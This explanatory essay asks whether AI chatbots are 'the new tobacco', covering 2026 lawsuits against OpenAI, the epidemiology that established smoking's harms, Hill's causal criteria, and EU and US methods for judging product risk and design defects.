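# Comparing the risks of AI systems with those of tobacco and other hazardous products

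## What is being compared when people call AI "the new tobacco"?

Campaigners, lawyers, doctors and politicians often compare AI with tobacco, and they mostly mean chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some worry about suicide or dependence. Others object to how technology companies behave, or want lawsuits and laws like those governments used against cigarette makers.

A 2026 case shows how easily people mix these concerns. On 1 June Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed an 83-page complaint that described ChatGPT as a dangerous product, alleged that it had played a part in mass shootings and had led some users to kill themselves, and sought to hold the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. A week later Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, compared the case with those of the 1990s,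 when almost every US state sued the tobacco industry and the settlements cost it hundreds of billions of dollars. Stan took the phrase "Big Tobacco moment" from Ed Markey, a US senator who had used it in March about social media, and applied it to chatbots.

Others have also extended concerns about social media to AI. In an open letter to chatbot companies, reported by 404 Media, 44 US attorneys general wrote that social media had harmed children partly because government watchdogs were too slow, and that the potential harms of AI "dwarf the impact of social media". Their claim about AI was a forecast. Much of the talk of a "new tobacco" is still about social media. Evidence about a feed that ranks other people's posts does not automatically apply to a program that writes its own replies.

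### Three claims in one phrase

People who liken chatbots to cigarettes may be making one or more of three claims. The first, about *harm*, is that chatbots injure people in a similar way to smoking, or on a similar scale. The second, about *conduct*, is that technology companies, like tobacco companies, knew of harms and hid or denied them. The third, about *remedies*, is that the rules and lawsuits that worked on tobacco would work on chatbots.

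In May 2026, Wes Streeting, who had resigned as Britain's health secretary earlier that month, made versions of all three comparisons in one sentence, which Business Manchester (2026) printed. He said that social media "should be treated like tobacco" (remedies), that it is "extremely addictive, bad for our health" (harm), and that "Big Tech is borrowing the Big Tobacco playbook to avoid regulation" (conduct). The "playbook" is the set of tactics that cigarette makers used to delay new laws. As a first step, Streeting wanted to ban social media for under-16s.

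The claims about harm, conduct and remedies each need different evidence. To compare harm, researchers have to count injuries and work out how many the product caused. To compare conduct, they have to establish what company staff knew, when they knew it and what they told the public, usually from internal documents. To compare remedies, they need a record of what past laws and lawsuits achieved and some reason to expect the same result with a different product. The comparison can hold for one claim and fail for another. For example, a company might hide the dangers of a product that injures very few people, or be candid from the start about one that injures many.

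*Why comparing social media and tobacco misses the point* (3 June 2026), a blog post by the British anti-smoking charity Action on Smoking and Health (ASH), separates the claims most clearly. ASH noted that tobacco kills nearly two-thirds of long-term users but declined to rank the harms, because "harm is not a competition". It did see a similarity in how the industries behave, since technology firms, like tobacco firms before them, lobby hard against regulation that could threaten their profits. On remedies, ASH argued that smoking fell because governments acted, and that an industry that profits from a harmful product cannot be relied on to fix the problem itself.

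This endorsement is limited. Most large industries lobby against regulation, and ASH's post did not offer the evidence needed to support the stronger accusation that technology companies knew of injuries and concealed them. Nor did ASH propose copying any particular tobacco rule. It listed the British ones (smoke-free workplaces, standardised packaging, graphic warnings, an age of sale that rises each year) to show that public support grew as each policy came in. Most of these rules have no obvious counterpart for a chatbot. The post is entirely about social media, but the way it divides the question is useful for the AI debate.

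The cognitive scientist Olivia Guest bases the comparison on corporate conduct, arguing in *We've been here before!* (2026) that AI companies are knowingly misleading the public to sell their products, as other industries did before them. This argument would hold even if chatbots turned out to injure very few people.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, accepts that there is harm to address but wants different remedies. It writes in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) that child suicides and violent shootings "establish a clear need" for chatbot rules. But it rejects what it calls the "online addiction" narrative and opposes applying social media measures such as age verification to chatbots.

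Critics can also accept that AI companies behave like tobacco companies but look to another industry for the remedy. Luca Belli, who co-founded Twitter's team for machine-learning ethics in 2017, complains that chatbot companies, like social media companies before them, run their own safety tests and ask the public to trust them. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026) offers European food law as a model. That law defines what "safe" means, and public authorities take samples to check.

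Comparisons of harm can be about its kind or its scale. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) likened chatbots to drugs in their pattern of dependence, but added that drugs kill many more people every year than chatbots ever will. A chatbot might therefore cause a similar kind of harm to a cigarette, but on a far smaller scale.

Remedies can be right in principle but too weak in practice. LSE Business Review's *Is big tech facing its big tobacco moment?* (2026), which compares technology with tobacco, argues that fines on social media firms are rising but are not yet large enough to change behaviour. It says success depends on litigation, regulation and public pressure together making harmful design unprofitable.

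### What the prime minister and the doctors said

Two other statements from May 2026 reached a wide audience as comparisons of harm. Mette Frederiksen, the prime minister of Denmark, spoke at a conference on AI and child safety, probably the Copenhagen Youth AI Summit of 12 May. Common Sense Media's *Leaders Gather for Inaugural Copenhagen Youth AI Summit* (2026) lists her among the speakers. According to Jaano Junction's *Would rather let kids smoke than use social media*, she told the audience that, were her own children still small, she would sooner see them smoking than "left alone on social media". She then added that as prime minister she would not say that.

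Taken literally, the remark treats smoking as the lesser of two dangers. ASH reported that Frederiksen later said she wanted to draw attention to the risks children face online and did not mean to play down smoking. Retellings tend to omit that she spoke of children left alone on social media. According to the headline of Republic World's *Danish PM Frederiksen Ignites Online Debate*, for example, she would rather her children smoke than use social media at all.

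The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, whose 22 members are professional bodies of British doctors, fared worse in the press. In late May it sent the government a 50-page response to a consultation on children's lives online. Reuters headlined its story *Social media as bad for children as smoking, British doctors say* (2026). ITV News, Sky News and the Manchester Evening News also described the Academy as calling social media "as bad as" smoking, while the Independent and the i paper wrote "as dangerous".

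The Academy had written nothing of the kind. Fact-checkers went through the submission for Full Fact's *Senior doctors didn't say social media was as bad for children* and found four mentions of smoking:

- Unlimited exposure to technology "ranks alongside smoking and wearing seatbelts in cars as a unifying force" for doctors.
- Some people argue that there is only a correlation between screens and harm, as some did about smoking and seatbelts in the 1960s and 1970s, but there is "an overwhelming consensus" that excessive screen time can harm the young.
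- Because doctors do not record patients' use of technology, they cannot understand its effect on health as they might with alcohol, smoking or exercise.
- Doctors "said the same things" about seatbelts and smoking, and the population paid while the profession failed to press the argument.

None of the four passages ranks one harm against another, and the Academy confirmed this to Full Fact. The Independent corrected its article, and the BBC changed a similar headline. Three of the passages mention seatbelts, but no outlet on Full Fact's list reported that social media was as bad as driving without a seatbelt.

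The Academy compared the position of doctors now with their position on smoking in the past, when many were also convinced of a danger before the proof was complete. Its chair, Jeanette Dickson, urged colleagues to speak out "rather than passively wait for someone else to prove causation" (The Star, *UK medics*, 2026). The weakness of this argument about when to act is that smoking is a persuasive precedent because everyone now knows the suspicion was right, while a suspicion that later proves false looks the same at the beginning. Scientists do not generally agree that screen time overall harms children.

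The submission did compare conduct, which a count of the word "smoking" misses. The Academy cited Tracy Daszkiewicz of the Faculty of Public Health, whom The Spectator Australia (2026) quotes on a "structural conflict between profitability and child wellbeing" that has arisen before in public health with tobacco, alcohol and gambling.

The newspapers also overstated the findings of the Academy's survey. Several reported that half of 454 doctors treated, at least once a week, a child whose distress or injury was linked to online content. The doctors had actually been asked how often they *suspected* that a case "could be linked to exposure to screens and devices". Any doctor could answer, and nobody weighted the replies to match the profession, so the survey records what concerned doctors suspect and cannot show how many children screens have injured.

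### Hazard, exposure and risk

Professional risk assessors use three terms that are more precise than "as dangerous as". A *hazard* is something that can cause injury, whether or not anyone encounters it, so bleach is a hazard even in a locked cupboard. *Exposure* is how many people encounter the hazard, how often and for how long. *Risk* combines the probability that the hazard causes an injury with the severity of that injury. Locking the cupboard reduces exposure, and therefore risk, without changing the hazard.

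The distinction between risk per user and total harm matters most for products with very many users. If a product seriously injures one in a million of its billion users, it injures a thousand people. A product that seriously injures half of its thousand users injures five hundred. The second is far more dangerous to each user, but the first does more damage in total. A claim that chatbots are, or are not, as dangerous as cigarettes could be about either measure.

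The comparison also depends on which chatbot the speaker has in mind. A *companion chatbot* is one that a company designs, or a person uses, to simulate a friend, partner or confidant. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) distinguishes general assistants, which answer a question before the session closes, from companions, which have a persistent character and a continuing relationship with the user. People can confide in general assistants too, so *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026), by the consumer group Public Citizen, treats "companion-like" products alongside companions proper. The exposure of a person who asks ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet once a week has little in common with that of a lonely teenager who talks to an artificial partner every night.

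### Why the category matters

Public Citizen calls AI companions "unsafe and defective", and "defective" is a legal term. *Product liability* law requires makers and sellers to pay for injuries that defective products cause. Under *strict liability*, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless.

A ladder can illustrate the main kinds of product defect. If one ladder is made with a cracked rung, only that ladder is defective. If the maker designed the whole line with a base too narrow to stand steadily, every ladder has a *design defect*. *Failure to warn* is liability for not telling users about a danger the maker knew of or should have known of, such as the weight at which the ladder buckles. A design defect claim about a chatbot might be that the company built it to keep a distressed user talking. A failure-to-warn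 claim might be that the company knew this could happen and did not warn users.

States can also sue a company for deceiving its customers, which is a separate wrong from selling a defective product. In October 2026, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had misled consumers and that the company had failed to protect children, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children* (2026).

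Whether any of this law applies depends on what kind of thing a chatbot is. A company can usually sell an ordinary product without permission, but if the product proves unsafe, a regulator can have it recalled and injured people can sue. A drug company has to satisfy a regulator before it can sell a new drug, so the company bears the burden of proof from the start. Speech gets the most protection, especially in the United States, where the First Amendment limits what laws and lawsuits can punish, even when a reader comes to harm by acting on what someone wrote.

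If a teenager dies after talking about suicide with a chatbot for weeks, the questions that follow depend on how the chatbot is classified. If it is a product, a court will ask whether its design was defective and whether the defect caused the death. If it is more like a medicine, the question is why the company could offer it to teenagers before showing that it was safe. If its replies are speech, the company may win before a jury hears any evidence about the design.

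Tobacco does not fit neatly into any of these patterns. Governments left cigarettes on sale but imposed age limits, warnings and restrictions on where people may smoke. "Treat it like tobacco" is therefore another option, but it is vaguer than it sounds unless the speaker says which rule they mean.

### Who stands where

Plaintiffs' lawyers, many state attorneys general and consumer groups such as Public Citizen argue for the product view, which opens the way to damages and penalties. Public health scholars tend to start with the industry. Britain's Faculty of Public Health classes social media as a "commercial determinant of health", meaning a way that companies' pursuit of profit affects people's health, and it would apply precautionary principles where the evidence is still emerging.

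Free-speech advocates take the media view. The lawyer Preston Byrne argues that social media apps are publishing platforms and that using one is much like reading or watching television. His *"Social Media Is as Dangerous as Smoking" Is a Lie* (2026) rejects the comparison of harm outright. Free-market think tanks, and those that take money from technology companies, usually warn against broad new rules, but they don't necessarily oppose every rule, as ITIF's position shows.

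Legislators have to make decisions while the debate continues. In August 2026, ITIF counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots and several federal ones. One federal bill, S. 3062 (text on Bill Sponsor), would have Congress find that chatbots expose children to "grooming, addiction, self-harm, and harm to others", which is implicitly a comparison of harm. JCOTS, a commission of Virginia's legislature, studied two chatbot bills, and its *Supplementary Report* (2026) advised lawmakers to regulate design features rather than content, which would avoid some of the dispute over speech.

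## What did the case against tobacco rest on?

Lung cancer killed 612 people in England and Wales in 1922, and 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors thought better diagnosis explained the rise. Others suspected a new cause. One candidate was dirtier air from car exhaust, tarred roads and coal fires, and the other was cigarette smoking, which had spread over the same decades.

The physician Richard Doll and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out to test both. *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) reported the results for smoking from a *case-control study*, which compares the pasts of people who already have a disease with those of similar people who don't. In 1948 and 1949, four interviewers questioned 709 lung cancer patients in 20 London hospitals. For each one, they also questioned a patient without cancer, of the same sex and about the same age, usually in the same hospital.

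Nearly all the men smoked, so there were few non-smokers to compare with the smokers. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer had never smoked regularly, compared with 27 of the 649 men without cancer. The amounts smoked were more informative. Among the smokers, 26% of the men with lung cancer smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the others. From figures like these, Doll and Hill estimated the *relative risk*, meaning how many times more common the disease is among smokers than non-smokers. Above the age of 45, it was about 19 for ten cigarettes a day, 26 for twenty and 49 for thirty-five. They called their assumptions "admittedly speculative" because they had to infer the smoking habits of all London from those of their patients without cancer. Later work roughly halved these estimates.

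Doll and Hill considered other explanations for why lung cancer patients reported more smoking. The interviewers usually knew who had lung cancer and might have pressed those patients harder about smoking. But 209 patients whom the interviewers believed to have lung cancer turned out not to have it, and their recorded smoking matched that of the other patients without the disease. The interviewers' expectations had therefore not produced the difference. The cancer could not have led people to smoke either, since they took up the habit before they had symptoms. The remaining explanation was an unknown factor that made people smoke and also gave them cancer 20 to 50 years later, and Doll and Hill could not think of one.

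Doll and Hill reported that patients who inhaled seemed to be at no greater risk than those who didn't. This result did not fit with their others, and they left it unexplained.

### Fifty years of doctors

Case-control studies depend on what sick people remember. A *cohort study* avoids this by recording people's habits first and then waiting to see who falls ill. In 1951 Doll and Hill sent a questionnaire to British doctors, who were easy to trace because they had to stay on the medical register to practise. Two thirds replied, including 34,439 men. Researchers asked the men about their smoking again at intervals and followed them until 2001, by which time more than 25,000 had died.

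Doll, Peto and colleagues (2005) reported in *Mortality from cancer in relation to smoking* that lung cancer killed about 17 in every 100,000 men who had never smoked each year. The rate was 131 among men who smoked up to 14 cigarettes a day, 234 for 15 to 24, and 415 for 25 or more. These rates are about 8, 14 and 25 times the rate for non-smokers. This steady rise in risk with the amount smoked is called a *dose-response relation*. A group of 13 other cancers, which caused 638 deaths in total, showed no such pattern.

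Doll, Peto and colleagues (2004), in *Mortality in relation to smoking*, found that most of the extra deaths among smokers came from heart disease, lung diseases other than lung cancer, and other cancers. Men born between 1900 and 1930 who kept smoking cigarettes died about ten years younger, on average, than men who never smoked. Those who stopped at 50 regained about six of those years, and those who stopped at 30 regained nearly all of them.

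Researchers estimate the share of smokers killed by smoking by comparing their death rate with that of non-smokers of the same age. If smokers die at twice the rate, about half of their deaths are extra, and if they die at three times the rate, two thirds are. The ratio was about two for doctors born in the 1900s and three for those born in the 1920s, who had smoked more heavily from an earlier age. ASH's figure of nearly two thirds is therefore at the top of this range. Doll and colleagues thought "about half" was the safer figure for other populations. Both figures apply only to people who keep smoking.

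The doctors were all men, but a large British study from 2025, *Associations between tobacco smoking and mortality*, found broadly similar relative risks in women.

The full danger of smoking took decades to show. In the 1950s, doctors in their seventies and eighties who smoked died at only 1.16 times the rate of those who had never smoked, because many had taken up cigarettes late. By the 1990s, the ratio for doctors of the same ages was 2.83. Results from the first 20 years of the study therefore badly understated the harm of a lifetime's smoking.

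In 2014 the US Surgeon General estimated that smoking killed more than 480,000 Americans a year. The World Health Organization puts tobacco deaths worldwide at more than seven million a year. Both totals include deaths from secondhand smoke. Doll and colleagues projected about a billion deaths this century if smoking patterns held.

### The 1964 report

Official bodies took more than a decade to settle on the conclusion that smoking causes lung cancer. Surgeon General Leroy Burney had blamed smoking for the disease in 1957 and 1959, but officials in the Kennedy administration hesitated to act, so Burney's successor, Luther Terry, appointed a committee of ten scientists. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* (Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta, 2006) describes how Terry protected the committee from charges of bias. He chose only scientists who had taken no public position on smoking,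 and he let the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade group, strike any name from the list of candidates.

Terry released the report on Saturday 11 January 1964, partly to limit its effect on the stock market, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*. The Surgeon General's Advisory Committee on Smoking and Health had combined seven cohort studies covering 1,123,000 men. It found that the death rate was about 70% higher for cigarette smokers than for non-smokers, and about 40% higher even for men who smoked fewer than ten cigarettes a day (*Summaries and Conclusions*). The average smoker's risk of lung cancer was nine to ten times a non-smoker's, and a heavy smoker's was at least 20 times. In the two studies that recorded how deeply men inhaled, inhalers fared worse, unlike in the London hospitals.

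### From association to cause

The committee thought statistics alone could not prove a cause. Its chapter *Criteria for Judgment* named five tests of whether an association is causal: consistency, strength, specificity, timing and coherence. A year later, *The Environment and Disease* (Hill, 1965) extended the list to nine. Epidemiologists still use Hill's list, and it is the natural standard for judging any claim that a new product injures people.

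| Consideration | Question | Evidence on smoking and lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How much more common is the disease among exposed people? | About ten times, and 20 to 30 times in heavy smokers |
| Consistency | Do different researchers and methods agree? | 28 of 29 case-control studies and all seven cohort studies found the link |
| Specificity | Does the exposure go with particular diseases? | Smokers died more often of many things, but the excess was far larger for lung cancer |
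| Timing | Did the exposure come first? | Patients had smoked for decades before they fell ill |
| Dose-response | Does more exposure bring more disease? | The death rate rose in step with cigarettes a day |
| Plausibility | Does biology offer a mechanism? | Smoke contains chemicals that cause cancer in animals |
| Coherence | Does a causal reading fit what else is known? | Lung cancer rose after smoking did, and mostly in men, who smoked more |
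| Experiment | Does removing the exposure help? | Risk fell in people who stopped |
| Analogy | Has something similar proved harmful? | Hill gave no example from smoking |

Hill listed strength of association first because a strong association limits what a hidden factor could explain. If a gene, rather than smoke, caused the cancers and also made people want to smoke, it would have to meet two conditions to produce a tenfold difference by itself. It would have to be at least ten times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and it would have to raise the risk of cancer at least tenfold. *Cigarette Smoking and Lung Cancer* quotes an early version of this argument, according to which nobody had found or even suggested such a factor. If a product's users had only a 50% higher risk, many ordinary differences between users and non-users could account for it.

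Hill considered no item on the list indispensable, except in the loose sense that a cause has to come before its effect. He also warned against dismissing a cause because the association looked slight. The evidence on mechanism was incomplete even for smoking, since by 1964 researchers had tried and largely failed to give laboratory animals lung cancer with tobacco smoke.

In practice, committees gave some criteria more weight than others. Parascandola and colleagues pooled the case-control studies available to the Surgeon General's experts in 1964 and 1982 and calculated odds ratios, a measure close to relative risk for rare diseases. The experts never called smoking a cause where the pooled ratio was below 3. For cancer of the oesophagus, the ratio was 2.4 in 1964, when they did not call smoking a cause, and 3.1 in 1982, when they did. For bladder cancer, it was about 2, and they did not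 call smoking a cause in either year. Scientists now accept that smoking causes both cancers, so the method protected against false alarms but missed some real, weaker effects for decades.

Analogy is the weakest support on Hill's list, and calling chatbots "the new tobacco" is an argument by analogy. Hill's own example was a much closer comparison, between two drugs taken in pregnancy. After thalidomide was found to cause birth defects, he argued, doctors would be right to accept slighter evidence against another such drug.

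Hill also addressed the question that the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges raised about acting before the proof is complete. He thought the evidence needed depends on the consequences of being wrong. Slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, since a mistaken restriction would do little harm. Hill wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes they enjoyed. A rule that limits how a chatbot talks to children late at night might need less evidence than one that takes chatbots away from adults.

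### Why tobacco was easy to judge

One advantage for smoking researchers was that the product was nearly uniform. Cigarettes were similar enough that patients could report their dose as a number smoked. Doll and Hill also converted pipe tobacco to this measure, treating an ounce a week as four cigarettes a day. When interviewers questioned 50 patients again at least six months later, the answers varied but were consistent enough to show general trends.

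Lung cancer was also rare in people who did not smoke, so it had a low *base rate*, which is how common an outcome is before any effect of the product. At non-smokers' rates, fewer than 14 of the doctors who were still smoking would have died of lung cancer between the ages of 35 and 84, but 218 did. A high base rate makes it harder to show that a product causes a disease. In the studies behind the 1964 report, heart disease accounted for 45% of smokers' extra deaths and lung cancer for only 16%, but heart disease is common in everyone, and smokers died of it at only 1.7 times the usual rate. The committee called smoking a cause of lung cancer in men but would not say that its causal role in heart disease was proven, although it thought it prudent to assume one.

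No study found an amount of cigarette smoking that was clearly safe, so regulators had no safe limit to debate. This was less true of other forms of tobacco. In 1964 the committee found that men who smoked fewer than five cigars a day died at about the same rate as non-smokers.

Finally, there was little to set against the harm. The committee believed that smoking had real benefits, mainly for mental health, but knew of no way to measure them and chose not to weigh them against the hazards. Leaving them out hardly affected the verdict on a product that kills about half of its persistent users, but the same omission could determine the verdict on a product that injures few people and helps many.

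### Not a "consumer product"

ASH calls tobacco the deadliest consumer product ever sold. That is right in everyday English, but the Consumer Product Safety Act, the main US federal law on the safety of household goods, excludes "tobacco and tobacco products" from its definition of a consumer product (GovInfo). The Act's purpose is to protect people from "unreasonable risks of injury", according to the copy published by the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which enforces it. The federal law on hazardous household substances has a similar exception, printed in OpenJurist's *15 USC 1261*.

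These exceptions limit what regulators can do, but they do not stop smokers from suing under state product liability law, or states from bringing the claims that ended in the 1998 settlement with the cigarette makers.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, had long said it had no power over tobacco. It reversed that position in 1996, reasoning that nicotine is a drug and that cigarettes are devices for delivering it. It issued rules to limit sales and advertising, especially to minors. Tobacco companies sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled five to four against the agency.

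The Court reasoned that cigarettes are so dangerous that the FDA would have to ban them if they came under its law, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), a summary of the case. But Congress had spent 35 years passing laws on cigarette advertising and warning labels, which made sense only if cigarettes stayed on sale. The majority concluded that Congress had never meant the FDA to regulate cigarettes.

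Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009, 45 years after Terry's report, through the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. The FDA gained a tobacco centre that could regulate how companies market cigarettes and what goes into them, including nicotine levels. Moses describes the centre and its powers in *The "Big" Blueprint*, a Stanford student paper on whether the same model would suit technology companies.

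In the United States, a campaigner who wants chatbots treated like tobacco is asking for an industry-specific law that leaves the product on sale but controls how companies make and market it. Ordinary product regulation would instead mean safety standards and recalls, under an Act that has never applied to cigarettes.

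## How do regulators measure the risk of an ordinary product?

When inspectors in an EU country find a badly made hammer on sale, they have to decide how dangerous it is and what to do about it. The European Commission's *Risk Assessment Guidelines for Consumer Products* (2019) break that judgement into small steps. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024) kept the method almost unchanged and made it binding on national authorities from December 2024.

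The assessor first writes an *injury scenario*, a short account of how the product could hurt someone. In one of the Commission's examples, a hammer's head is made of weak material and breaks as the user knocks a nail into a wall. A piece flies into the user's eye and blinds it.

Next, the assessor rates the injury on a scale from 1 to 4. A level 1 injury needs only first aid. A level 2 injury may need a hospital visit, but the person recovers more or less fully within six months. A level 3 injury, such as blindness in one eye, normally requires a hospital stay, and its effects last longer than six months or are permanent. Level 4 covers death and severe disability, such as blindness in both eyes.

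The assessor then estimates the probability of each event in the scenario:

- The head breaks at some point in the hammer's life: 1 in 10, based on a test of its strength.
- A piece hits the user: 1 in 10, because the upper body fills about a tenth of the space into which pieces can fly.
- The piece hits the head: 1 in 3, the head's share of the upper body.
- The piece hits an eye: 1 in 20, the eyes' share of the head.

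Multiplying these gives 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/3 × 1/20, or 1 in 6,000. Finally, regulators look up the risk level in a grid.

| Probability over the product's lifetime | Level 1 injury | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | High | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| More than 1 in 10 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| More than 1 in 100 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
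| More than 1 in 1,000 | Low | High | Serious | Serious |
| More than 1 in 10,000 | Low | Medium | High | Serious |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| More than 1 in 1,000,000 | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

A level 3 injury with a probability of 1 in 6,000 is a high risk, one step below the top.

This result depends on the estimates used. If the head had a 1 in 20 chance of breaking instead of 1 in 10, the overall probability would be 1 in 12,000 and the risk only medium. The Commission therefore tells assessors to repeat the calculation with higher and lower estimates. Sometimes the risk level stays the same. In another example, a candle containing seeds flares up, sets fire to the curtains and poisons people with smoke. The risk is serious whether the chance that anyone inhales the smoke is 5% or 0.1%.

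Most products can hurt people in several ways, and the scenario with the highest risk decides the rating. In the Commission's folding chair example, the chance of a minor pinch is 1 in 500, which is a low risk. The chance of losing a finger is 1 in 6,000, which is a high risk, so the chair is rated high risk. Assessors do not add the scenarios together, because they could easily invent hundreds and raise the total without limit. Splitting a scenario into too many steps makes the risk look too low, because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied together. The 2024 regulation allows at most five steps, while the lost-finger scenario had used seven.

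A product's estimated risk depends on people's behaviour as well as on its materials. Parents put protectors into electrical sockets to stop small children from poking metal objects into them. In one example, a badly made protector sticks to a plug and comes out with it unnoticed. The Commission estimated that this made a fatal shock more likely than if the socket had never had a protector, at about 1 in 6,000 compared with about 1 in 27,000. It assumed that a child playing near the supposedly safe socket would be alone half the time, compared with one time in a hundred near a bare socket.

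Assessors also have to consider uses the maker did not intend, because people ignore or misunderstand warnings. If a shop sells a lamp among its toys, the assessor should consider what happens when a child uses it. An assessment does not require a record of accidents. Authorities usually assess a product before it has hurt anyone, and the Commission warns them not to treat a lack of accidents as a sign of low risk.

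The probability in the grid is for one hammer over its lifetime, however many the company has sold. Authorities consider sales later, when they decide how to respond, and a lesser risk may need quick action if millions of people own the product. A serious risk can lead to a recall, while better instructions may be enough for a lower one. In 2025, authorities sent a record 4,671 alerts through Safety Gate, the EU's warning system for dangerous products, according to the European Commission's *Increased action against dangerous products in the EU in 2025* (2026). Cosmetics and toys accounted for more than half of the alerts.

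The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) explain that a safe product under EU law may carry minimal risks that are acceptable and compatible with its use, so a chainsaw can be more dangerous than a toy and still count as safe. The definition covers mental as well as physical health, and the law now extends to software.

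### What makes a risk "unreasonable"

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) relies more on injuries that have already happened, and sets its priorities mainly by how often and how badly products injure people. Its sources include death certificates and the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System, which collects records from a sample of hospital emergency departments. CPSC estimates of what injuries cost leave out deaths, injuries treated in doctors' offices and many illnesses caused by chemicals. The law excludes tobacco from the agency's remit, and emergency department records would in any case be poorly suited to detecting a disease that takes 30 years to appear.

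Before making a safety rule, the CPSC must find that the rule is reasonably necessary to reduce an "unreasonable risk of injury". Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, it must consider how much the public needs the product and how the rule would affect the product's usefulness, price and availability. The rule's benefits must bear a reasonable relationship to its costs, and it must be the least burdensome rule that adequately reduces the risk.

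The Fifth Circuit (1978), a federal appeals court, illustrated this weighing with an example from a Senate report. A sharp knife may pose a reasonable risk because a blunt one would be useless, but the same blade in a child's cutlery set might pose an unreasonable risk.

The case was about the first safety standard the CPSC ever issued, for swimming pool slides. Adults who slid headfirst could hit the bottom of the pool and break their spines. The agency had found 11 cases of paraplegia in six years, with more than 350,000 slides in use. By the industry's figures, the risk was about one in 10 million, lower than the average person's risk of being killed by lightning. The judges thought the injury so terrible that a rule might still be justified if it reduced the risk and left the slides available and useful. But nobody had tested whether the CPSC's warning signs would work, so the court set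 aside that requirement, along with one for a chain to keep children off the ladder.

The judges also said that a risk may be reasonable if consumers have accurate information and still choose to take it. Congress created the CPSC partly because, in the words of the Act, complex products often leave users unable "to anticipate risks and to safeguard themselves adequately". On this view, the case for regulation is stronger when the danger is hidden or users are too young to judge it.

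Lawn mower injuries, by contrast, were common but less severe. Mower blades injured about 77,000 Americans a year, about 9,900 of whom lost at least one finger or toe, according to the Fifth Circuit's *Southland Mower Company v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1980). The CPSC required shields that would keep a model foot away from the blade. It estimated that the shields would cost about $4 a mower and prevent 13,000 injuries a year. Manufacturers accepted the foot test at the back of the mower but objected to it at the chute where the cut grass comes out. The CPSC's evidence for the chute was one injury in a nonrandom sample of 36, and the court struck out that part of the rule. The court said the agency can act on less likely injuries when they are more severe, but the risk must be real rather than speculative.

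A court may throw out a safety rule because the analysis behind it is poor, even if the product has killed children. The CPSC counted at least 209 fatal and near-fatal strangulations of young children by the cords of blinds and other window coverings between 2009 and 2021. For 123 of them, it could not tell whether the product was ready-made or custom-made. In 2022 it voted unanimously to end the sale of most corded custom products. It projected benefits of about $23 million by putting a money value on each death or injury the rule would prevent. The D.C. Circuit threw the rule out in *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2023), partly because the agency had not published the incident reports behind its estimate. FDA Law Blog's *CPSC Decision Highlights Some Don'ts of Agency Rulemaking* (2023) points out that the agency had also calculated the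 costs from the prices of ready-made products, which the rule did not cover.

An EU authority can act against a hammer that has hurt nobody, while the CPSC usually needs a record of injuries to make a rule. This is partly because the EU method is used to rate particular products found on sale, and the CPSC's test applies to standards for a whole class. The difference matters a great deal for a new product, because the EU method gives an early answer that may rest on guesses, whereas the American test gives a firmer one after people have been hurt.

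### How courts judge a design

Courts usually consider a product's safety after someone has been injured. In the United States they use two main tests for a design defect, and states differ over which one applies.

Under the *consumer-expectations test*, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The test comes from the second *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law that the American Law Institute published in 1965. According to its commentary, good tobacco is not unreasonably dangerous merely because smoking may be harmful. The test therefore tends to protect makers of products widely known to be dangerous and to favour people hurt by products they had every reason to think safe.

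Under the *risk-utility test*, the jury weighs a design's dangers against its benefits, and in many states the injured person has to show that a safer design was feasible. If widening the base of the ladder with the narrow base would add $5 to its cost and prevent one fall for every 10,000 ladders sold, and each fall costs $100,000 in injuries, then the narrow base saves $5 per ladder but costs $10 in injuries, so the design is defective. Juries rarely have such precise figures, and they also have to consider whether a wider base would make the ladder too heavy to use. The Institute made a version of this test its main standard for design defects in its third *Restatement*, published in 1998.

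California allows both the consumer-expectations test and the risk-benefit test. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), its Supreme Court ruled that once an injured person shows that a product's design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the same court limited the consumer-expectations test to cases where jurors can judge from everyday experience how safe a product should be. The test doesn't suit a claim about a car's wheel assembly, for example, because most people don't know how one should behave in a particular kind of crash.

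Companies cannot assume that customers will use a product only as intended. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court held that carmakers must take reasonable care to limit injuries in crashes, because crashes are a foreseeable part of driving. General Motors had argued that it did not have to design cars for collisions, since nobody buys a car in order to crash it. If a customer misuses a product in an unforeseeable way, the company may owe less or nothing.

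### Comparing unlike risks

The EU grid gives a hammer and a folding chair the same rating, which helps officials set priorities. When someone compares a chatbot with a cigarette, listeners also hear a judgement about whether people should tolerate the risk. Research suggests that people do not make that judgement by counting deaths.

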